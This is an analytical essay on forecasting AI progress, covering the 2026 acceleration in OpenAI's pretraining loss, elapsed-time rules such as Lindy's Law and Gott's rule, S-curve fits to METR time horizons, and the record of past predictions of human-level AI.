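*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a METR analysis by Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast. If the new pace held until November, the loss fell by 0.117 over those nine months, putting OpenAI about four and a half years ahead of its old trend. That is a large lead, but well short of the ten years that AI Impacts requires for a substantial jump.

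The figure of seven depends on how one draws the earlier trend line, and METR later gave a range of four to ten, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). One reason is that the earlier decline was far from linear. Loss dropped by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which came out about four months apart. It then stayed almost level for nearly three years, except for GPT-4.5, a larger model that reached 0.876 in early 2025. Mowshowitz notes how little separates GPT-4 from GPT-5.2.

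Improvement resumed with GPT-5.3, but GPT-5.5 was only about level with GPT-4.5, so part of the steep fall was a return to a loss OpenAI had already reached. If we count only the best loss so far, it fell by 0.114 between late 2022 and February 2026, or about 0.035 a year. The new pace is four and a half times that rate.

### Why steady scaling should bring smaller and smaller falls

Suppose compute grows by a factor g every year and the avoidable part of the loss falls as a power law with exponent a. Then

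loss after n years = E + R × rⁿ, where r = g^(−a)

E is the floor that no model can beat, and R is the avoidable loss at the start. Since r is below 1, each year's fall is smaller than the last by the same factor. For illustration, let us start from GPT-4's 0.91, set the floor at zero, use the exponent of 0.05 from the 2020 scaling experiments, and let compute grow 4.1-fold a year, as it has for notable models:

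| Years after GPT-4 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.848 | 0.790 | 0.736 | 0.686 |
| Fall during the year | 0.062 | 0.058 | 0.054 | 0.050 |

Steady progress in algorithms doesn't change this pattern, because it works like extra compute and only makes r smaller. The yearly falls in loss can grow only if the inputs grow faster than before or a better training recipe changes the curve itself.

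OpenAI's loss shows the opposite pattern. It hardly fell in the years when the formula gives the largest falls, then fell steeply afterwards. The level it reached is less surprising than the timing. In the example, loss reaches 0.76 about 2.6 years after GPT-4, in the autumn of 2025, and OpenAI reached that level in 2026. On these assumptions, the company had only caught up with the loss that steady scaling would have produced.

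The answer depends on the assumptions. With a floor of 0.5 and an exponent of 0.15, loss reaches 0.76 after 2.2 years, but with a floor of 0.65 it takes four years, in which case OpenAI was ahead of schedule. Pachocki concedes that nobody knows the floor. Without knowing it, we can't tell from the chart how much further loss can fall. The chart also doesn't show what a model at the floor could do, so it provides almost no evidence about sufficiency.

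### A backlog of research and compute

The LessWrong forum commenter gw thinks public information already explains most of the break (*gw's Shortform*, 2026). According to gw, it was widely known that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, then described a model from around March 2026, internally named Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. GPT-6.2 followed five or six months later, by gw's estimate. Outside estimates put the largest training runs at three to four months, so OpenAI had time to scale up at least once more, using computing power that had accumulated in the meantime.

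gw does not claim to know that this is true, but calls it the null hypothesis and criticises METR for leaving it out. It has the advantage of explaining the plateau as well as the plunge. The size is also about right. With no floor and an exponent of 0.05, going from 0.91 to 0.76 takes (0.91/0.76)²⁰, or about 37 times the compute. That would be an extraordinary increase for one year but is ordinary growth for two and a half. The main weakness is that gw relies on executives' remarks and industry reports, and fitted the story to the chart after seeing it.

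Some algorithms would make such a release more abrupt, because they help much only at large scale. Davidson gives an invented example with mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of the network for each token. It might make training 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰ operations and 4 times as efficient at 10²⁵. A company that kept finding such improvements but could not complete a larger training run would see little benefit for years, then most of it at once when it completed one.

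Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) describe the same mechanism in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. They warn that if companies agreed to cap their models' loss, unused algorithms would accumulate, and a company that later broke the cap could return very quickly toward the original trend.

### More compute, better recipes or help from AI

The chart shows dates but not training compute, so it is hard to say whether OpenAI simply used more compute. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, would have liked the same plot with compute on the horizontal axis. GPT-4.5 shows that a larger model could lower the loss even during the plateau. But compute alone could explain the break only if OpenAI's training runs grew much faster in 2026 than in earlier years, which again raises the question of the backlog.

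Better algorithms and data certainly contributed something. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reports that nearly all the evidence suggests the compute needed for a given level of capability falls severalfold each year, perhaps tenfold or more. These estimates are so uncertain that relaxing some assumptions could change them by close to a factor of ten. But they describe a pace that was already fast before 2026, and the question is what changed in February.

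Help from AI would mean a real change in the pace of progress, and METR found that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before. But in the same post Pachocki says that an avalanche of fundamental advances in pretraining could conceivably come as soon as 2027. That sounds like something that had not yet happened at OpenAI, so the post is weak evidence that AI's own research caused the break.

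The backlog is the best supported of these explanations for OpenAI. AI may well have helped engineers work through it faster, and nothing OpenAI has published separates the two effects.

### Problems with the measurement

Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, suspects that the shape of the curve is an artifact of how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI itself acknowledges the sample of code is small. The chart also may not correct for a change between GPT-4 and GPT-4o in how OpenAI's models split text into tokens. If the new method needs 5% fewer tokens for the same code, each token carries more information, so a model that predicts the code equally well has a loss per token about 5% higher, or 0.045 on a loss of 0.9. That is more than half of the improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. An uncorrected change of this size would make the plateau look flatter and the break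 sharper than they were.

Another objection is that newer models train on more code, so they could get better at predicting OpenAI's code without getting better at much else. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, checked this by measuring open-weight models' loss on web text, on code and on a mixture of other material, all of it newer than the models' training data. The three losses rose and fell together closely enough that the choice between them made little difference to the results. This weakens the objection for code in general, but Ivanov didn't test OpenAI's models or use OpenAI's code sample.

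### Anthropic's curve

*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), published in response on December 4, presents Anthropic's own loss curve and argues against relying on loss alone. Jared Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, led the 2020 scaling experiments. The curve runs from the first Claude to internal models. As Faisal (2026) explains in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, only the shapes of the two companies' curves can be compared, because each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units.

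According to Techkoll, METR found that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though the change is less clear than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was nearly flat. This difference supports the view that OpenAI's plateau came from its own failed runs and not from a limit to pretraining. It also counts slightly against the backlog as a full explanation for the faster progress, because Anthropic had no plateau to recover from. Its smaller speed-up, if real, must have another cause.

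### What loss leaves out

Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for example for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. But it ignores reinforcement learning. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models (it labels the scores as Anthropic's version of the ECI):

| Model | Pretraining loss | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
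| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same pretraining loss, but o3 scored 22 points higher. Models without reasoning training had been gaining 6 points a year, so this gap equals more than three and a half years of their progress. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than either model but scored 12 points below o3. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet, from 3.5 to 3.7, also had about the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

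Kaplan also objects to limits based on loss because developers can shift a model's loss by changing how they train or test it, and because a limit might push them toward more reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. As an extreme example of the first problem, Larsen and colleagues describe a model that never produces the letter Z. It gives Z a probability of zero, so its loss on any text with a Z is infinite, yet it could be extremely capable.

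Ivanov estimated how much of recent progress does not show up in a loss curve. For 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, a formula using only the base model's loss and release date accounted for 90% of the variation in ECI scores. At a fixed loss, scores still rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open-weight models were gaining 13.3 points a year, so an estimated 52% of their progress (confidence interval 35 to 75%) came from something other than lower loss. Ivanov was unsure whether this also holds for the leading companies' models.

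### Why the capability indexes show no break in 2026

If falling loss contributes about half of the gains, a sevenfold change in its pace should be visible in the ECI. GPT-4.5's loss was 0.028 lower than GPT-4o's, and its ECI score was 10 points higher. At that rate, the fall in loss from 0.90 to 0.76 would add roughly 50 points, while the ECI has been rising by about 14 points a year. Some of GPT-4.5's advantage probably had other causes, so 50 is probably too high, but even half of that would be noticeable. Yet neither the ECI nor METR's capability index changes slope when the pace of loss does. The ECI's slope changed in 2024, while OpenAI's loss was flat.

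METR researchers offered a possible explanation on December 5, in a note that Techkoll describes as less thoroughly reviewed than METR's usual reports. Models differ in how well they use extra output tokens, for instance to reason at length before they answer. Progress in this skill can raise benchmark scores even if the base model hardly changes. Both indexes let models use as much output as they need, so they measure progress in this skill together with progress in the base model. OpenAI's balance between the two has shifted over the years.

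With invented numbers, 12 of 14 points in 2025 might have come from better use of output and 2 from lower loss, while in 2026 the split might have been 4 and 10. The total would still rise in a straight line. This requires one kind of progress to slow down just as the other speeds up. That would be a coincidence unless the company was moving researchers and computing power from reinforcement learning back to pretraining, which is plausible but undocumented. If METR's explanation is right, a test that allowed every model the same small amount of output should show a break in early 2026.

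### One company's break as evidence about smoothness

OpenAI's loss did not fall smoothly over calendar time, but the chart leaves out the inputs, so it doesn't show whether loss falls smoothly as developers add them. If OpenAI's usable compute and algorithms stayed the same for two years and then improved sharply, all 13 models could lie on one smooth scaling curve. If the inputs grew steadily, the scaling curve itself was not smooth. OpenAI could settle this by publishing the training compute of each model.

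The plateau shows how forecasts from such a chart can go wrong. At the end of 2025, an analyst with OpenAI's private figures would have seen almost no improvement since GPT-4, apart from one large model that scored below o3, and could reasonably have concluded that pretraining was exhausted. That conclusion would have been badly wrong within months. An analyst with Anthropic's figures would have had no reason to conclude that pretraining was exhausted.

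A break at one company can also look like a break in the whole field. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a page of notes the blogger has kept adding to, finds that the industry's speed-up on the ECI in 2024 was mainly OpenAI's and looked general because OpenAI was in the lead. The lowest loss across all companies may have fallen more evenly than OpenAI's, but nobody can check this while each company uses its own data. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily build a shared test set.

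The next few models should help show whether the new pace will last. At 0.156 a year, OpenAI would go from 0.76 to 0.69 in a little over five months, while at the old pace it would take more than three years. A company can use up a backlog only once, so if gw is right, the decline should soon slow. If AI is doing a growing share of the research, the decline should continue at this rate or get steeper.

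## How long the trend will last: elapsed-time rules and S-curve fits

Even a forecaster who can't tell whether OpenAI is working through a backlog or getting help from AI knows the trend's age and its shape so far. Some forecasts of when AI progress will slow use only the trend's age. Others fit a curve that levels off and read the ceiling from it. Both kinds are evidence about whether the trend will continue, but not about whether continuing would be enough to reach human level, since a trend can run for decades and still end below it.

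### Gott's rule and Lindy's Law

*The Lindy Effect* (Ord, 2023) describes how the astrophysicist Richard Gott estimated how much longer the Berlin Wall would last when he visited it in 1969, eight years after it was built. Gott had no reason to think he had come at a special point in the Wall's history, so he treated his visit as a random moment between its construction and its fall. That gave him a 50% chance of being in the middle half of its life. If he was at the start of the middle half, eight years was a quarter of the Wall's life and 24 years remained. If he was at the end, eight years was three quarters of its life and 2⅔ years remained. Gott therefore estimated a 50% chance that the Wall would last between 2⅔ and 24 more years. It fell 20 years later, and he published the method in *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects* (1993).

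The general rule takes three steps. Let t be the age of a process, T its total duration and y some further period.

1. If the present is a random moment in the process, the fraction t/T is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The chance that it is at most x is therefore x.
2. The process lasts at least y more years if T is at least t + y, which is the same as t/T being at most t/(t + y).
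3. So the chance of lasting at least y more years is t/(t + y), and the chance of ending sooner is y/(t + y).

When y equals t, the chance is one half. This is Lindy's Law. If we know only how long a process has lasted, it has even odds of lasting at least that long again. The mathematician Benoît Mandelbrot named the law in 1982 after an anecdote about comedians' careers and a delicatessen called Lindy's. The blog post *Against the Copernicans* (2007) gives the probability that the remaining life is between a and b times the age as 1/(a + 1) − 1/(b + 1). Its author distrusts all attempts to get precise probabilities from so little data.

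### Alexander's figures for AI

Scott Alexander applied the law to AI in two essays in May 2026. In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, he recommends it as the default for people who do not claim to understand what drives a trend. He dates the scaling era from 2019, which makes it seven years old. The law then gives a 2/(7 + 2), or 22%, chance that the era ends within two years.

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Alexander responds to people who think that language models can never reach human-level intelligence and conclude that it must be far away. He estimates the chance that the next big advance arrives within y years as y/(t + y), where t is the number of years since the last advance of that size. This chance reaches 25% when y = t/3. The transformer was nine years old, so an equally large advance has a 25% chance of arriving within three years. Alexander dates modern deep learning to 2010,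 16 years earlier, so an advance of that size has a 25% chance of arriving within 16/3 years, or just over five. Someone who thinks language models can't reach human-level intelligence can therefore still expect human-level AI fairly soon.

The arithmetic is right, but the answers depend heavily on the date one starts from. Here is the seven-year trend with other starting points:

| Start of the trend | Age in May 2026 | Chance it ends within 2 years | Within 10 years |
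|---|---|---|---|
| AI becomes a field, 1956 | 70 years | 3% | 13% |
| AlexNet, 2012 | 14 years | 13% | 42% |
| GPT-2, 2019 | 7 years | 22% | 59% |
| First reasoning models, September 2024 | 1.7 years | 54% | 85% |

The last row fits Alexander's explanation best. He writes that a forecast of when a trend will change shape should depend on the time since its last change, and the Epoch Capabilities Index changed slope in September 2024, when its growth sped up. Gott's rule gives the chance of a change in either direction, so the 22% covers a further speed-up as well as a slowdown.

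The choice of landmark matters just as much. All but one of these come from Alexander's list:

| Most recent advance of the required size | Age in 2026 | 25% chance of another within | Even odds within |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning training, 2024 | 2 years | 8 months | 2 years |
| Chatbots trained on human feedback, 2022 | 4 years | 16 months | 4 years |
| Transformer, 2017 | 9 years | 3 years | 9 years |
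| Deep learning, 2010 | 16 years | 5 years | 16 years |
| Backpropagation, 1986 (not on the list) | 40 years | 13 years | 40 years |
| Multi-layer perceptron, 1967 | 59 years | 20 years | 59 years |

The rule also uses only the current gap between advances, not the earlier ones. If the multi-layer perceptron, deep learning and the transformer were equally large advances, there have been three in the roughly 69 years since the first neural networks. At that average rate, the chance of another within three years is 1 − e^(−3 × 3/69), or 12%, about half of Alexander's figure.

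Alexander thinks the law is too pessimistic because the number of AI researchers has grown so fast. If research effort doubled every three years, the total work done since 2017 would double in another 2.7 years. Applying the law to work rather than years would then give even odds of a transformer-sized advance within 2.7 years instead of nine. But later discoveries may take more work than earlier ones. Alexander believes that in most fields the two effects roughly cancel, which would bring the estimate back toward nine years.

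### Three versions of the law

In one place Alexander writes that a process will "on average" last as long again, and in another that this is the median forecast. Ord shows that the two cannot both hold at every age. The general form is

chance of lasting at least y more years = (t/(t + y))^α

With α = 1, the median remaining life equals the age, and the average is infinite because a few processes last extremely long. With α = 2, the average remaining life equals the age. Ord also describes a model in which something's health rises and falls at random until it hits zero, which gives α = ½ and a median remaining life of three times the age.

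If a trend has lasted seven years, the chance that it ends within the next two is 22% with α = 1, 40% with α = 2 and 12% with α = ½. Alexander's 22% uses the median version of the rule, the one that follows from Gott's argument. Reading "on average" literally, as a mean, gives 40%.

### When age is a poor guide

Gott usually states the rule as a 95% range for the remaining lifetime, from 1/39 of the present age to 39 times that age. In *Longevity of the Human Spaceflight Program*, Gott (2007) reports how the rule did for the 313 heads of state and government in power on the day his 1993 paper appeared. Of the 312 cases that were settled, assuming that nobody stays in office past the age of 100, 295 (94.55%) fell inside the range. So did all 40 of the Broadway and off-Broadway shows that had closed by then. The rule did well on these tests, but its range is so wide that a seven-year trend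 could last anywhere from about two months to 273 years more.

The physicist Carlton Caves objected that such tests show something weaker than Gott needs. Caves (2008), in *Predicting future duration from present age*, agrees that in a large random group about half the members are in the first half of their lives. It does not follow that a particular member of known age has even odds of living as long again. Otherwise a 60-year-old would have a 50% chance of reaching 120. Once we know the age, the right calculation is

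chance of lasting y more years = (share of such things that last t + y years) / (share that last t years)

This equals Gott's rule only if the probability of a total duration T falls as 1/T². Caves concludes that the rule is the best bet when nobody can identify a relevant time scale, but that somebody can identify one for most human activities.

In 1999 Caves offered to bet against Gott's rule. He listed 24 dogs that belonged to people in his department and picked the six that were over ten years old. For each one he offered to bet Gott $1,000, at two-to-one odds in Gott's favour, that it would not reach twice its age. Gott declined, and none of the six dogs lived to twice its 1999 age. Gott replied that the rule works for a dog picked at random, and that the oldest dogs in a group are special by definition. Caves has the stronger argument, because a forecaster who wants to know about one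 dog, or one trend, already knows its age and usually knows something about how long such things last.

For AI, some time scales are known. Public text is finite, and companies have limited money and electricity for training. Alexander accepts this and says that understanding the process is the best way to forecast it. He is arguing against people who predict a slowdown without a model of what will cause it.

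AI may also fail Gott's condition that the observer arrives at a random moment. Gott would not use the rule at a wedding to predict how long the marriage will last, because the guests have come to see its beginning. Many people started asking how long AI progress would last because it had recently become impressive. The rule's forecast is too short if that puts them near the beginning of the trend, and too long if public excitement peaks just before a trend ends, as it can in a financial bubble.

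Ord shows that a trend's age can help predict how much longer it will last even if the trend never becomes sturdier, because survival is evidence that it was sturdy from the start. If half of all trends have a 10% chance of ending each year and the other half have a 50% chance, a new trend has a 30% chance of ending in its first year. After seven years, 48% of the sturdy trends survive but only 0.8% of the fragile ones do, so a trend that has lasted that long is almost certainly sturdy and has only about an 11% chance of ending in the next year.

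Ord finds that the pattern survives even if a trend's risk of ending rises over time, as long as that risk grows no faster than some power of the trend's age. The pattern disappears when the risk grows exponentially, as the risk of death does in human old age. This could apply to scaling, because the compute used for notable models grows about fourfold a year. If the risk that developers stop rises in proportion to the compute they need, the trend's long history is no reason to expect it to last much longer.

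### Davidson's semi-informative priors

The same kind of reasoning can be applied to human-level AI itself, by treating each year of research as a failed attempt. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, starts from Laplace's rule, under which the chance of success after n failures is 1/(n + 2). With 64 failures from 1956 to 2020, the chance of success in the next year is 1/66, and the chance of at least one success by the end of 2036 is

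1 − (65/66 × 66/67 × … × 81/82)

The neighbouring terms cancel, so the product is 65/82 if we count all 17 factors, or 65/81 if we count only the 16 years from 2021 to 2036. Either way, the chance of success is about 20%. Gott's rule gives the same answer, 16/(64 + 16), because the two rules use nearly the same mathematics.

Davidson rejects this result because Laplace's rule would have been far too optimistic in 1956. Before any research had taken place, it would have given a 50% chance of success in the first year and a 91% chance within ten years. The answer also depends on the arbitrary choice to count each year as one attempt. If each month counts as an attempt, the chance of success within ten years rises to 99%.

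His remedy is to choose a sensible chance of success for the first year, based on other ambitious technologies and common sense. He settles on about 1 in 300, with a plausible range from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. In the simplest version, if the first attempt has a chance of 1/N, the next attempt after n failures has a chance of 1/(N + n). With N = 300, the yearly chance falls from 1/300 to 1/364 after 64 failed years, and the chance of success by 2036 is 1 − 363/379, or about 4%.

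So 64 years without success hardly change the estimate, and anyone who gives human-level AI a very low chance must have thought it extremely hard from the start. But measuring researchers' work instead of years raises the central estimate from 4% to 8%, and measuring compute raises it to 15%, because both have been growing fast. Davidson's overall estimate was 8%, with a plausible range of 1% to 18%.

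These estimates are better than Gott's rule because their starting assumption is explicit and can be based on evidence from other technologies. But they leave out all evidence about how close AI is to human level, as Davidson acknowledges. If nobody has built human-level AI by the end of 2026, the calendar version gives a 2.6% chance (1 − 369/379) that someone will in the ten years to 2036. The estimate has fallen since 2020, although AI became far more capable in those years. A method that counts only failures should get little weight once better measurements are available.

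### An S-curve through METR's results

A chart of such measurements may show whether a trend has begun to bend. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, took METR's time horizons, the lengths of task that models complete half the time, for 15 frontier models from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max. They fitted an S-curve:

horizon = γ × σ(δ₁ × release date + δ₂)

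Here σ is the S-curve between 0 and 1, γ is the ceiling, and δ₁ and δ₂ set how steep the curve is and when it rises. METR had also tried an S-curve and found an inflection point far in the future. In the new fit, the inflection point was June 6, 2025, eight months before the paper appeared, so growth would already have begun to slow.

An S-curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point. METR's estimates for o3, which came out seven weeks before the inflection date, range from 92 to 110 minutes. A forum commenter, tdko, lists 110 minutes for Grok 4, which came out five weeks after that date. The curve was therefore at roughly 100 minutes at its inflection point, which puts the ceiling at about 200 minutes.

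An inflection point is very hard to find from early data. The percentage by which an S-curve falls below the matching exponential equals the percentage of its ceiling that it has reached. The gap is 1% at 1% of the ceiling, 10% at 10%, and 50% at the inflection point. METR's measurements are not precise enough to show such gaps. Its 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5 ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, an elevenfold range. The task set that Ge and colleagues used had only 14 tasks of eight hours or more. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) raised that number to 31.

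### What the errors measure

Ge and colleagues report a mean squared error of 27 for their S-curve and 340 for METR's exponential, which correspond to typical misses of about 5 and 18 minutes. However, the comparison is biased towards the S-curve for several reasons.

The errors are measured in minutes rather than as a proportion of each model's horizon, so the newest models largely determine the result. A curve that predicts five minutes for GPT-2 instead of two seconds is 150 times too high, but its squared error is only about 25. A curve that misses GPT-5's 137 minutes by 10% has a squared error of 188. Missing the newest model by 71 minutes would be enough to produce METR's 340, even if every other model were exactly right. Fitting in minutes therefore gives little weight to the early years of growth, which are the main evidence for an exponential.

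METR instead fitted the logarithm of the horizon, so that a twofold error counts the same for every model. Each curve does best on the measure it was fitted to minimise. The S-curve also has three adjustable parameters to the exponential's two, and both were judged on the same 15 models used to fit them. Ge and colleagues admit all of this and call the comparison unfair. They say they aimed to show that forecasts of exponential growth are fragile, and they consider continued exponential growth plausible.

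Later models, which were not among the 15, give a fairer test. The forum post *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50%-time horizon of around 4 hrs 49 mins* had already reported a result above the ceiling, though the wide confidence interval leaves room for doubt. Claude Opus 4.6 came out in the same month as the paper, with a horizon of about 12 hours. Even the lower end of its interval, 5.3 hours, was well above 200 minutes. METR's original exponential also predicted too short a horizon, but it came much closer.

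This refutes one S-curve, but the general warning still holds. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a 2026 analysis, fitted four curves to METR's newer data: an exponential, two that could accelerate and one that levels off. All four fitted about equally well. The exponential reached a horizon of one month in September 2028 on average, one of the accelerating curves in November 2027, and the levelling curve almost never did. Past data are not enough to choose between these forecasts, so the choice requires an argument about causes.

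### Progress as a product of S-curves

Ge and colleagues do offer such an argument. They suggest that AI's ability is the product of several technologies, each of which follows its own S-curve. Base models improved rapidly and then slowed because scaling became too expensive. Reasoning training arrived in 2024 and kept overall ability rising, but it will slow too. The effects of the two technologies multiply because reasoning training needs a good base model and makes it much more useful.

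Their theorem covers a simplified case, with a fixed number of S-curves of equal steepness whose inflection points are evenly spaced. Before the first inflection point, the product of the curves grows exponentially. Each time a curve passes its inflection point, growth continues at a slower rate. After the last inflection point, the product is already at least a quarter of its maximum, so it can grow at most fourfold from then on.

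In this example, ability is the product of two S-curves with inflection points in years 4 and 8, σ(year − 4) × σ(year − 8). The table shows ability as a percentage of its ceiling. The bottom row adds a hypothetical third technology that arrives later and eventually multiplies ability by 100, through the factor 1 + 99 × σ(year − 12).

| Year | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
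| First curve | 2% | 12% | 50% | 88% | 98% | 99.8% | 99.97% |
| Second curve | 0.03% | 0.2% | 2% | 12% | 50% | 88% | 98% |
| Product of the two | 0.0006% | 0.03% | 0.9% | 11% | 49% | 88% | 98% |
| With a third technology | 0.0006% | 0.03% | 0.9% | 13% | 137% | 1,125% | 4,960% |

By year 6, the first curve has nearly levelled off, but the product has grown almost twelvefold in two years because the second curve is rising. Growth then stops if there are only two technologies, but with a third, ability grows more than tenfold between years 6 and 8 and eightfold between years 8 and 10. Up to year 4, an analyst could not tell the last two rows apart.

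The plateau therefore follows from fixing the number of technologies in advance. The theorem proves that progress ends if no new technology arrives, which hardly anyone disputes, but it provides no evidence about whether one will. Ge and colleagues make much the same point. They see METR's forecast as a bet that breakthroughs will keep coming, and they leave experts in the field to judge how likely that is.

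The simplified model also conflicts with METR's data. The growth rate of a product of S-curves can only fall, because each curve's growth rate falls from the start. But the doubling time of METR's horizons shortened from seven months to about three and a half. A product of S-curves can speed up only if a new factor enters it, like the third technology in the table. The version that Ge and colleagues fitted to the data allows this, because reasoning enters as an extra factor that starts at 1.

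That version put the inflection point for base models in November 2024 and for reasoning in June 2026. Its forecast stayed close to METR's exponential until about July 2026, then levelled off. METR had stopped adding models to its chart by then, so nobody can check the plateau on the same scale. Other evidence is against a plateau. METR found in November that some abilities were still growing exponentially, and OpenAI's pretraining loss began to fall much faster in February 2026, when the base models' S-curve should have been flattening.

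It is also unclear how many technologies belong in the product. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), attributes past gains in algorithmic efficiency largely to many small changes. If so, the product has dozens of factors and no single one can end the trend. Gundlach and colleagues instead found that two large changes accounted for most of the gains, which would make progress depend much more on the next large change.

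### Whether a successor arrives on time

Alexander argues that if language models stop improving, a new paradigm will most likely take over at that point and progress will continue at the same rate. In his view, companies have no reason to risk money on an untested method while the present one still works. If the present one stalls, he expects "a few months of confusion" while companies try out proposals they already have. Scaling up the transformer took years, but he argues that scaling up the successful proposal will not, because the data centres already exist.

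Some of the historical evidence supports him. Airspeed and chess records both kept rising through changes of technology. The best recent example is OpenAI, whose capability scores rose faster once reasoning models arrived, while its pretraining loss was on a plateau.

In other cases the successor took much longer:

| What stalled | What restored progress | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Perceptrons, 1969 | Backpropagation, 1986 | 17 years |
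| Deep neural networks, late 1990s | AlexNet, 2012 | About 15 years |
| Gains in Go from faster computers, about 2000 | Monte Carlo tree search, 2006 | About 6 years |
| OpenAI's pretraining loss, 2023 | Reasoning models, September 2024 | About 18 months |
| Airspeed record, 1976 | Nothing so far | 50 years |

The table overstates the usual wait because it lists only stalls, leaving out cases where one approach smoothly replaced another. Early neural network researchers also had a tiny fraction of today's money and computing power. But the airspeed record shows that ample engineering skill won't end a stall if nobody wants to pay for the next step.

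Alexander's "few months" is also hard to reconcile with his own use of Lindy's Law. If the last advance as large as the transformer came nine years ago, the chance of another within any given six months is now about 0.5/9.5, or 5%. The two claims are consistent only if the successor already exists and companies have ignored it because they did not need it. That is possible, since the main ideas behind AlexNet were decades old, but it is more plausible for an advance the size of reasoning training than for one the size of deep learning.

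The claim that progress would continue at the same rate has less support, because new methods have tended to change the rate of improvement. Reasoning models improved more than twice as fast as the models before them, and the transformer's advantage over older networks grew with scale. A company might also overlook a successor method it already has if that method outperforms current methods only in very large training runs.

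## How past forecasts of AI compare with what happened

People have been predicting human-level AI since the 1950s, so their forecasts form a reference class too. If most of them named dates that were too early, we should push back the dates in new forecasts, much as British planners add to the budget of a new railway. In 2025 and 2026, however, most forecasts of what AI would be able to do were too low, although people often argue for later dates on the grounds that AI has been repeatedly overhyped.

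### The early wave of optimism

Muehlhauser (2016) tested the claim that AI has been repeatedly hyped, in a study for the Open Philanthropy Project. He read several histories of AI and checked many well-known predictions against their original sources. Hype about human-level AI peaked between 1956 and 1973, when several leading researchers expected it within a few decades. The mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that machines would begin to improve themselves explosively in 1978. By 1970 he expected an "ultraintelligent machine" in about 1994, give or take ten years.

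After 1973, few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term prospect. The boom of the early 1980s was mainly about narrow expert systems, and a search for published predictions of when human-level AI would arrive found only three from 1971 to 1992. The record therefore contains one clear wave of over-optimism about human-level AI. By Laplace's rule of succession, one failure in one case gives a two-thirds chance that the next wave will also be too optimistic, but a single case is very weak evidence.

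Some of the best-known quotations are also misleading. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it, and the article contains many errors, including the wrong first name for Alan Turing. Herbert Simon did write in 1960 that machines would within twenty years be capable of "any work that a man can do". But in the same passage he expected people to keep an economic advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment.

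Other researchers were more cautious. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27% expected human-level AI within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years and 42% in more than 50. Nobody had built it by 2022, so almost three in five were too early, though the rest may still be right. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, suggested in 1961 that recognising patterns and translating languages might require a new type of computer, in which no single component has a simple function of its own. Neural networks fit this description fairly well. Muehlhauser guesses that 40 hours of study at the time would have brought him closer to Shannon's view than to Simon's, though he admits that hindsight makes this hard to know.

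### Armstrong and Sotala's database

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, looked for patterns in 257 predictions made since 1950. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI, and Armstrong reduced each to a single year, usually the midpoint of a range or the year to which the predictor gave a 50% chance. The dates were often 50 years apart, so many must be badly wrong.

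Armstrong and Sotala also used the database to test two popular theories about when people predict AI will arrive. One is that people predict it for the end of their own lives, in time to save them from death. Only 12 of 55 predictions (22%) fell within five years of the predictor's expected death, which is poor support for the theory. The other is that people always predict AI is about 20 years away. Of the 62 predictions that Armstrong and Sotala attributed to experts, 21 (34%) were for 16 to 25 years ahead, which they considered weak evidence for the theory.

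Their most striking conclusion was that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's, but it came from a misread spreadsheet. As Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, explains, the column they used did not record who was an expert. It recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority or on something else, such as a model, and several people appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala agreed with the correction. Armstrong then sorted the predictions by the predictor's field:

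| Group | 10–25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on general AI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

The groups now look quite different, although the numbers in each are small. One likely reason is that optimists are more likely to choose a career in the field. In *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015), AI Impacts guesses that this makes the median date in the most optimistic groups about two decades earlier. It also guesses that public statements are biased by up to another decade, because people are more likely to publish early dates. The collection is also far from a random sample. Muehlhauser found that about 70% of the predictions in a 65-prediction version came from the first AI scientists, a close circle of futurists that formed in the 1990s, or people whom one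 blogger interviewed in 2011 and 2012.

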